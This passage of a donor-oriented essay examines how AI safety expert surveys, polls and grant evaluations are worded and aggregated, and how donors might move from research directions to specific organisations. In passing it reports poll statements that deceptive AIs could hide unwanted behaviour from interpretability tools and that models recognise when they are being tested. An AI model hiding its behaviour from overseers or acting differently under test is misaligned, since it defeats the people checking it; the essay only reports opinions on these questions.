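To isolate the effect of wording, a team would have to give each version of the question to a random half of the same sample. Nobody seems to have done this for causes or research directions, so a donor can't tell whether interpretability and evaluations would have kept their lead if AE Studio had asked alignment researchers what the field should prioritise.

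### Fifty good ideas

In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). The 51 who responded rated each statement on a five-point scale from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (+2), or answered "I don't know". On average, they agreed with every statement.

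Assessing risks before releasing a model and testing it for dangerous capabilities both averaged 1.9. Even the lowest-rated practice, notifying other AI companies, averaged 0.4. Respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings. When the team asked what was missing, respondents suggested another 50 practices.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that people agreed so readily because the statements were abstract. They didn't consider this a flaw, because they wanted to find points of agreement that companies and regulators could use. That was reasonable, since a company can adopt all 50 practices, but an agreement scale is poorly suited to helping a donor with one grant choose between them.

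Respondents can strongly agree with as many statements as they like. An expert who thinks outside audits would prevent a hundred times as much harm as screening customers may still strongly agree with both. Each then gets 2 points, so the scores don't reflect the difference.

A ranking of the 50 practices by average score partly reflects how many people object to each one. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%, and had the second-lowest average, at 0.6. Some of its supporters may have considered it the most valuable of the 50, but they could give it at most 2 points, the same score they might give a routine risk assessment.

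Rethink Priorities' 2022 question had a similar weakness, despite its "top priority" option. Respondents could use their highest rating more than once, and 26% gave it to both a cause aimed at the long-term future and one aimed at more immediate problems.

A fixed budget forces respondents to compare practices. If they have 100 points to divide among 50 practices, the average is 2 points per practice however enthusiastic they are, and an extra point for audits has to come from another practice. Questions about percentages work the same way, and Alexander's exchange rates between researchers and other goods force a similar comparison. The survey team also has to specify whether the budget covers everything the field spends or only new money. Some of the summit's attendees in 2026 were unsure which was meant.

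### Twenty seconds a question

In its first polls, in June 2026, CaML asked whether research into the suffering of digital minds was "sufficiently tractable to work on". A voter could agree without preferring that research to anything else. In July, CaML asked whether research on AI suffering had higher marginal value than research on AI consciousness. CaML explained in a footnote that this was about where to spend the next dollar, as it had for its statement about astronomical suffering and existential risk.

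One voter replied that the answer depended on what "consciousness" meant. Miles Tidmarsh, one of the organisers, said that the term was deliberately vague and roughly covered whatever people usually call AI consciousness research, or whatever organisations with grants for it do. This is a sensible definition for a donor, who can fund only the work that organisations offer to do. But another voter thought that studying either subject required studying both, which would leave no real choice between them.

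Vasco Grilo wanted to take part but didn't know how to answer, because Grilo's answers could have ranged from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions. One statement was that benchmarks, meaning standard tests of AI models, would become useless because models can tell when someone is testing them. Grilo wanted to know whether this meant 90% or 99.9% of benchmarks, which benchmarks it covered, and how useless they had to be. As a rule of thumb, Grilo suggested making every question clear enough to publish on the forecasting site Metaculus. Grilo accepted that fewer people would then take part, but said the existing results deserved very little weight.

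Jonah Woodward replied for CaML that he would think about how specific to make future questions, but that clearer questions might be less accessible. CaML had asked voters to spend less than five minutes on 15 polls, or under 20 seconds each, and precise definitions can take longer than that to read.

But some improvements would have been easy. Another statement was that if animals still existed after AGI, animal suffering "will not persist". One voter disagreed because suffering is part of any ecosystem, but would have answered differently about *most* animal suffering. Tidmarsh explained that CaML had only meant an overwhelming reduction, and that someone who expected suffering to fall by 99.9% should agree almost completely. Adding the word "most" would have brought the statement much closer to what CaML meant.

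CaML later published its promised comparison between its panel and forum voters, based on 1,444 forum votes, or about 96 per poll. Forum voters disagreed most about whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML thought some of this disagreement came from different reference points. People who agreed tended to mean that the subject gets little attention for its moral importance, while people who disagreed tended to mean that it gets a lot compared with how much the public cares. Someone could easily believe both, so donors looking for neglected work should ask what respondents are comparing it with.

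CaML added clarifications after hearing from the panel, so the panellists and the forum voters may have answered slightly different questions. The difference in wording probably explains little of the gap on astronomical suffering, because the statement already included the words "at the margin" and the panel was unusually interested in suffering. The panel was also so small that one member switching from +5 to −5 would have lowered its average on that statement from +1.2 to about +0.5.

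Of the forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, but the panel averaged only +0.4 on the scale from −5 to +5. Some panellists wrote that it would depend on details such as how strongly developers trained against the tools. The panel's average is hard to interpret because CaML couldn't distinguish a considered neutral answer from uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues avoided this problem by offering "I don't know" as an option, which about a quarter of respondents chose for one of the practices.

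### One worry or a probability

People also answer differently when they have to think of the options themselves. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Existential risk accounted for 3% of the answers, but even the largest category, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%.

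Misinformation came third, with 8.8%, when respondents had to name one concern. The same survey also let them choose as many possible harms as they liked from a list, and 77% chose misinformation, according to Tech Brew (2025). A list reminds people of worries they might not have thought of, and it doesn't make them choose between those worries. The single-answer question therefore missed most of the people who were concerned about misinformation, and it may also have missed many who were concerned about extinction.

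The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. In RAI UK's full published table, existential risk accounted for 3.4%, alignment and control for 4.0%, advanced AI for 2.0%, unspecified safety fears for 1.6% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Someone who counted all five as worries about losing control of AI could report up to 12%. The true figure would be somewhat lower if some answers fell into two of these categories. Also, not everyone who worries about alignment is thinking of a catastrophe.

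In late 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16%.

The two figures are compatible because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. Suppose every AI researcher is certain that AI will spread misinformation and thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction. They could all name misinformation as their greatest worry because it is already happening. Nobody in the first survey would then name existential risk, but the median in the second would still be 5%. Grace and colleagues found something similar among their own respondents. Of 11 troubling scenarios, the spread of false information caused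 the most concern, with 86% saying that it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. There is also good evidence that the numbers are unreliable. Grace and colleagues gave different groups of respondents different versions of the question. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10% when the question specified people's inability to control AI as the cause, twice the median when it asked about AI advances in general. As in the surveys of 2020 and 2021, respondents gave the narrower category the higher probability. One version got 661 answers and the other 1,321, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

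In one study, the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of very unlikely events. The long list of low probabilities in the 2020 survey of threat scenarios may have had a similar but milder effect.

O'Donovan and colleagues draw too much from their question when they call the 3% a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative long-term risks. A person's greatest worry depends on how likely, how soon and how bad they think something is, and the answer doesn't separate these. A 5% chance of extinction would be an enormous risk even if hardly anyone ranked it first. For a donor who wants to know whether experts take the risk seriously, the rough probabilities are a better guide than the 3%.

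### Same beliefs, different rankings

Grace and colleagues also asked several questions about the alignment problem. They found that 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other AI problems.

Answers to different questions can diverge like this even among people with the same beliefs. Three hypothetical researchers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, agree about everything in this table. The numbers are invented, and the first row is in percentage points of total risk.

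| Shared belief | Interpretability | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed if the direction succeeds | 10 | 6 |
| Chance of success with current funding | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of success with another $10 million | 20.5% | 7% |

A survey team asks them which direction is more important, which is more promising, and where the next $10 million should go:

| Question | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
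| More important | Interpretability | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| More promising | Interpretability | Interpretability | Theory |
| Next $10 million | Theory | Theory | Theory |

All three consider interpretability more important because its success would remove more risk. Ana takes "promising" to mean likely to succeed, and 20% is more than 5%. Ben multiplies the chance of success by the benefit, which gives 2 points for interpretability and 0.3 for theory. Chloe takes "promising" to mean having room to grow, and extra money improves theory's chances more.

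By the respondents' estimates, the next $10 million would raise interpretability's chance of success by half a percentage point, reducing risk by 0.05 points on average. The same money would raise theory's chance by two percentage points, reducing risk by 0.12 points. A donor who saw only the answers about importance or promise would probably fund interpretability and reduce risk by less than half as much.

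A survey team could ask for the numbers in the first table, so that donors could answer whichever question they cared about. But respondents would find some of those numbers very hard to estimate, and a small difference in an estimate could change the ranking. For example, if they thought the money would raise interpretability's chance of success to 21.5% instead of 20.5%, it would remove 0.15 points of risk, and interpretability would be the better choice.

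## From a promising direction to a gift to an organisation

A donor has to give to a particular group, not to a research direction such as interpretability, and the surveys of researchers contain almost nothing about which groups are good. The clearest exception is a by-product of AE Studio's 2024 survey, in which alignment researchers told the company where to send the $40 it had promised for each of them.

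### Ninety-three votes worth $40 each

In a footnote to its results, AE Studio listed where 93 researchers had sent the money:

| Organisation | What it does | Votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Part-time online research programme, open to newcomers | 37 | $1,480 |
| MATS | Full-time training programme with established mentors | 26 | $1,040 |
| FAR AI | Research nonprofit | 11 | $440 |
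| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy nonprofit | 8 | $320 |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Research centre at Oxford | 6 | $240 |
| Catalyze Impact | Helps people found AI safety organisations | 5 | $200 |

In some ways this was a better question than those in the survey. Real money was involved, respondents could pick only one organisation, and the $40 was clearly extra. But it wasn't their own money, and $40 makes so little difference to an organisation that few respondents can have thought about the choice for long.

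They also had to choose from a list. When Berg launched the survey, the announcement referred researchers to the form for the "specific options". METR, which specialises in evaluations, and Redwood Research both had staff among the respondents but received no votes, presumably because the form didn't list them. So although respondents rated evaluations and interpretability above other directions, they had little chance to vote accordingly.

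Loyalty probably explains some of AI Safety Camp's votes. Even without the seven respondents who said they were involved with it, the camp would lead MATS by at least 30 to 26. Former participants are harder to count. One respondent worked at AI Standards Lab, which began as a camp project, according to a testimonial on the camp's fundraising page. The camp would have lost first place if at least 12 of its 37 voters had chosen it only out of loyalty and none of MATS's had. That is plausible, since news of the survey had reached the camp's chat group, but people from MATS filled in the form too.

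Respondents may also have thought that the camp needed the money most. On 24 January 2024, ten days before the survey opened, its organisers warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024) that they were running the ninth edition without funding and could not afford to do so again. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, the camp had frozen $255,000 in case it had to return grants that FTX had paid for. It still had $99,000 from another funder, but only for participants' stipends. Five donors had offered $7,000 through the funding platform Manifund, which would return their money unless the camp raised another $21,000. The $1,480 from AE Studio's respondents was about 7% of that $21,000.

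A researcher could therefore have voted for the camp while believing that MATS was the better programme. One alumnus who commented on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* did think MATS was better, but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. If that is the ratio per participant, and a place at MATS costs $20,000 to $25,000, a place at the camp costs $400 to $500 and needs to do only a fiftieth as much good to be equally worth funding. The alumnus had not researched the costs, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

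By contrast, a gift to FHI could fund very little further research by the time of the votes. FHI had been one of the field's most influential research centres, but it closed in April 2024, only weeks after AE Studio stopped donating for new responses. Anyone who voted for it because of its past research was rewarding good work it had already done.

### Nine grants and six judges

The forecaster Nuño Sempere made a more careful attempt to compare organisations in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). Six friends or colleagues who knew something about AI safety, and whose judgement Sempere trusted, estimated the value of nine grants. The foundation had made the grants four years earlier, so some of their results were already visible. The judges had to estimate the difference each grant had made rather than the value of the project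 it paid for, because some projects would have found money elsewhere.

They first valued the grants using two methods. In one, they compared pairs of grants, such as "A is 2 to 10 times as valuable as B", and software turned the comparisons into a single scale. In the other, they sorted the grants into categories, compared each with a reference grant in its category, and then compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess. About a month later, most of them discussed the grants for an hour, and they then divided roughly 100 points among the nine grants.

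The same person often gave incompatible answers with the two methods. Five judges used both methods on all nine grants, which makes 45 pairs of estimates. Each estimate was a range that the judge was 90% sure contained the true value. In 19 pairs, the two ranges did not overlap. One judge's ranges overlapped for eight of the nine grants and another's for only three. The judges contradicted themselves within an hour or so, which suggests that a single quick rating of an organisation isn't worth much.

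After the discussion, the judges' ranges mostly overlapped. Sempere took this as a weak sign that they were accurate, but acknowledged that social pressure could explain it. The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the ranges were very wide. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, one judge's range was 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost any other. Another's was −16 to 54, so that judge thought the grant might have done harm. Sempere had also given everyone a briefing on the grants that included some opinions, which some judges said they found useful.

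The judges valued the grants very unequally, which is the most interesting result for a donor. Before the discussion, one judge gave the Oxford grant 71% of the total value of all nine, 3.3 times as much as the runner-up. Many judges gave most of the value to a single grant, and the judges widely regarded several others as close to worthless. All nine grants were for AI safety and had passed the same foundation's checks. If the judges were even roughly right, a donor who chooses a good direction and then picks an organisation in it at random could easily waste the money.

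Sempere now prefers a slower method for important decisions, which is to write down each step by which a grant might reduce risk and put a number on it. As an example, Sempere estimated the effect of GovAI, the research group that received the Oxford grant:

- There was a 12% chance that somebody would build AGI before 2030.
- If so, there was a 30% chance that it would happen in Britain.
- If it happened in Britain, there was a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the one to build it.
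- In that case, GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

Sempere estimated that GovAI reduced existential risk by 0.081 percentage points, but the numbers multiply to twice that, 0.162. When Sempere replaced the single numbers with ranges and changed some of them, the estimate became 0.52. The most important input, the improvement of five percentage points, rested largely on GovAI's Allan Dafoe having taken a senior job at DeepMind. A reader also objected that the calculation left out helping new people into the field, which GovAI probably considered its main contribution.

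None of these answers is reliable, but it is easy to see why. Sempere argued that explicit steps are useful because other people can check and challenge them. The mistake in the multiplication supports this, because nobody could find a similar mistake in a score given without steps, such as "71 out of 100".

The experiment with quick comparisons took 20 to 40 hours in total, or about three to five hours per grant. Sempere guessed that effective altruists make 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and that the equivalent of half to two full-time workers could assess them all this way. One of the judges later called the results mediocre but thought they were a good place to start.

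### Who helped people into the field

Many more people have answered surveys about which organisations influenced them. In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in protecting humanity's long-term future. Rethink Priorities surveyed about ten times as many effective altruists that year, but Open Philanthropy invited only people whose careers it or its advisers expected to do an unusual amount of good.

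Respondents rated how much each of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered them in having a positive impact. Each rating added 1 point for helping slightly, 3 for helping and 10 for helping a lot, or subtracted the same amounts for hindering. The careers service 80,000 Hours, CEA, FHI, and local and university groups did well on several measures. The best items earned about 40 times as many points as the worst, while Open Philanthropy had thought beforehand that a few might be more than 100 times as important as the others.

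Before showing respondents the list, Open Philanthropy had asked them to name the four factors of any kind that had helped them most, and the two rankings differed a good deal. Open Philanthropy itself came 13th or 15th, depending on the measure, when respondents had to think of answers themselves, and first or second when they saw its name on a list. It advised readers to mostly ignore the higher positions. Respondents may have credited it for funding other items on the list, and they knew it could see their individual answers. It also suspected that some people who saw an organisation's name answered the easier question of whether they liked it instead of whether it had helped them.

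Open Philanthropy weighted respondents by how much good it expected their careers to do. OpenAI did much better in the weighted results than in the unweighted ones because its employees tended to get high weights and to credit their employer.

In 2023 the foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey with 329 respondents. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, written by one of its grantmakers, 20% listed 80,000 Hours among their top four influences without prompting. Only 3% listed Redwood Research and 2%, or six people, listed MATS. A few months later, 26 of AE Studio's 93 voters chose MATS. The two surveys had different respondents and different questions. MATS had been running for only a year or two in 2023, so most people already established in the field had started without it.

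Influence is also a poor measure of research. Of the nine people who listed Redwood, seven named one of its training courses. A research group that discovered how to detect deception in AI models would get no credit in a survey like this unless the discovery had changed somebody's career.

The grantmaker concluded that programmes of this kind reliably change careers, because 60% of respondents listed at least one that the foundation's team was funding. That is decent evidence for training programmes and student groups as a class. But the foundation mostly surveyed people who had ended up doing the work it wanted, so it learned little about participants who left or were put off. It also can't be sure what the respondents would have done without the programmes. A colleague quoted in the same article, who had received a career grant from the foundation and a fellowship at GovAI, would probably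 have entered AI governance anyway, but much more slowly. A donor should credit those programmes with the time they saved, perhaps a year or two, rather than with a whole career.

Nobody seems to have published a poll in 2025 or 2026 in which AI safety researchers rated a broad list of organisations by name.

### Five steps from a direction to a gift

Whether a gift is worthwhile depends on several things besides how promising the research direction is. Suppose a donor has $500,000 and must choose between an interpretability lab and a theory group. The numbers are invented, and each point represents a fixed amount of good.

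| Step | Interpretability lab | Theory group |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the direction: good done by its first researcher in a year | 10 points | 6 points |
| Value of more work: share of that good the next researcher would do, given how many there already are | 20% | 50% |
| Quality of the organisation, compared with a typical one in its direction | 1.5 | 1 |
| Ability to use more money: extra years of research from $500,000 | 4 | 3 |
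| Share of this extra work that would not happen without the gift | 25% | 80% |
| Good done by the gift (all five multiplied) | 3 points | 7.2 points |

The theory group is the better gift by more than two to one, because hardly anyone else was going to fund it, while a large foundation would have paid for three-quarters of the lab's extra work anyway. Before other funders are considered, the lab leads by 12 points to 9 after four steps, because it works in the better direction, is better than its peers and can hire more researchers with the money.

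This slightly undervalues the gift to the lab, because the foundation could spend the money it saves on something else. A gift to the lab would free $375,000 of other funders' money, compared with $100,000 for a gift to the theory group. The lab becomes the better choice if other funders can do more than about 7.6 points of good with each $500,000 they save. A donor who trusts the large foundations to find excellent grants therefore has less reason to worry about replacing their money than one who thinks their next-best grants are poor.

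Surveys of research directions cover the first step and sometimes part of the second. Researchers working on the same direction can often judge the third. The organisation's budget and hiring record are the best guide to the fourth. Only other funders know much about the fifth step, which makes the largest difference in this example.

The fifth step can be hard to judge even in hindsight. AI Safety Camp ran again after its appeal, and Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, later thanked donors for getting the camp "out of a pickle" and reported finding the money for back pay and the tenth edition's salaries. The early gifts might only have spared the organisers some worry, if the camp would have found that money anyway, or a few thousand dollars might have saved the whole programme, if the organisers would otherwise have given up before it arrived. Donors in January 2024 couldn't have known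 which, and it still isn't clear.

FutureSearch tried to forecast the fifth step when it assessed 18 proposals in 2026. It gave the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI, a 78% chance of meeting its target with no gift and 81% with the full $171,000 it wanted. The gift would hardly change the outcome, though a donor looking for a likely success would choose Tarbell. FutureSearch gave AI Safety Camp, which was raising money for its twelfth edition, a 16% chance of seeing two of its projects adopted by recognised safety organisations or researchers. A gift of $50,000 would raise that to 26%. Per dollar, that is more than six times the improvement forecast for ControlAI, although 250 parliamentarians may well be worth more than two adopted projects.

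### Asking other people in the field

Peers' opinions deserve the most weight on the quality of an organisation. Peers know who finishes projects, whose results hold up, and whether the well-known person named on the website still does any of the work. In the discussion of the camp's appeal, one donor who had given €5,000 said that the research project begun there two years earlier was still going at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. The donor also thought that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended one of the camps, which the camp's accounts would not show.

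The opinion also came from someone who credited the camp with their career. People the camp didn't help are less likely to be in the field or to read the camp's fundraising appeals. Linda Linsefors, the other organiser, mentioned one participant who regretted taking part, but said that alumni regularly described how useful the camp had been.

Donors also hear different things depending on whom they ask. In November 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz recommended AI Safety Camp partly because "Everyone says they are great", a remark the camp quotes on its fundraising page. Earlier that year, a possible donor wrote on LessWrong that many people near the camp had said it had got worse. This person had decided not to fill the camp's funding gap, mainly because they distrusted one organiser's judgement about AI risk. An alumnus replied that the organiser had been posting equally odd things during an edition that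 was fantastic. Both potential funders relied on what other people said, and they reached opposite conclusions about the same small programme within a year. The alumnus's reply is more useful evidence because it concerns how the camp was run rather than the organiser's general reputation.

Independent evaluators are hard to find in such a small field. When the camp commissioned a report from the research consultancy Arb, some readers worried about a conflict of interest, and the organisers said they had shared that worry. One of Arb's leaders, Misha Yagudin, had taken part in early camps. The other, Gavin Leech, appointed an evaluator with no connection to the camp rather than doing the evaluation himself. Yagudin and Leech had also both been judges in Sempere's experiment. Appointing an outsider was a sensible precaution, but a donor would be partly mistaken to treat the two assessments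 as the work of separate groups of experts.

Shared funders create another problem, because researchers may hesitate to criticise a foundation that pays them or an organisation it likes. Open Philanthropy's jump to the top of the prompted results in 2020 fits this reluctance, though respondents may also have been sincerely grateful. Groups competing for the same grant have the opposite incentive, to rate each other poorly. None of these surveys measured the effect of this rivalry.

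Criticism is much less likely than praise to be published. Open Philanthropy encouraged respondents to be blunt, then published only the ten highest scorers on each measure, because it feared that readers would think worse of the rest than the evidence justified. In the 2025 edition of the list of nonprofits mentioned earlier, Zvi silently left out organisations he considered a poor use of extra money, as well as any that asked not to appear. Both policies are considerate, but a donor can't tell whether a missing organisation was rated poorly, asked to be left out or was unknown to the person who made the list. In the discussion that Trazzi started, Austin Chen of Manifund pointed out that large funders have little reason to publish their assessments, since they will get their money either way and publication can only cause them trouble.

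Looking at what people fund is one way around their reluctance to speak. For the 2023 giving season, GiveWiki combined the donations of 220 donors to 88 projects, nearly all connected with AI safety, and gave more weight to donors with better track records. FAR AI came first, followed by the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center. But 22 projects scored between 186 and 213, so, as GiveWiki noted, the order among them means very little.

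The bigger difficulty is that grants from large funds had strongly influenced the top three places. A donor who follows the ranking may be giving to the organisations that need the money least, and the donation will then raise their ranking further. GiveWiki had too little data to account for how much money each project still needed, and told readers to check that their choice was raising funds. It also suggested three less orthodox options that had scored almost as well with little or no help from professional grantmakers, though one of them, the Center on Long-Term Risk, owed 29% of its score to Open Philanthropy.

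When several funders choose the same project, their agreement is much better evidence in its favour if they decided independently than if the rest followed the first. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview of the field's funders, notes that Manifund gives money to "regrantors" who decide for themselves where to send it. But everything on Manifund is public, so later regrantors can see what earlier ones did.

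Professional grantmakers don't rely on peer opinion alone. Open Philanthropy described its 2020 survey as one of many kinds of evidence it used, not a replacement for its own view of what worked. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, told Trazzi that it looks for the best use of extra money and makes cost-effectiveness estimates. Neel Nanda suggested in the same discussion that people making such estimates should state a set of beliefs about AI, then estimate what another million dollars would do if those beliefs were true. Donors could then use the estimates that matched their own beliefs, which a single ranking of organisations doesn't allow.

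A rejection by professional grantmakers is also a kind of peer opinion, but it is hard to interpret. When the camp ran short of money, one commenter thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had turned it down for a good reason, and asked whether anybody had written the case against it. The donor who had given €5,000 was unimpressed by the funders' competence and gave their refusal little weight. Someone considering a gift can at least ask the organisation which funders have turned it down, and then ask those funders why.
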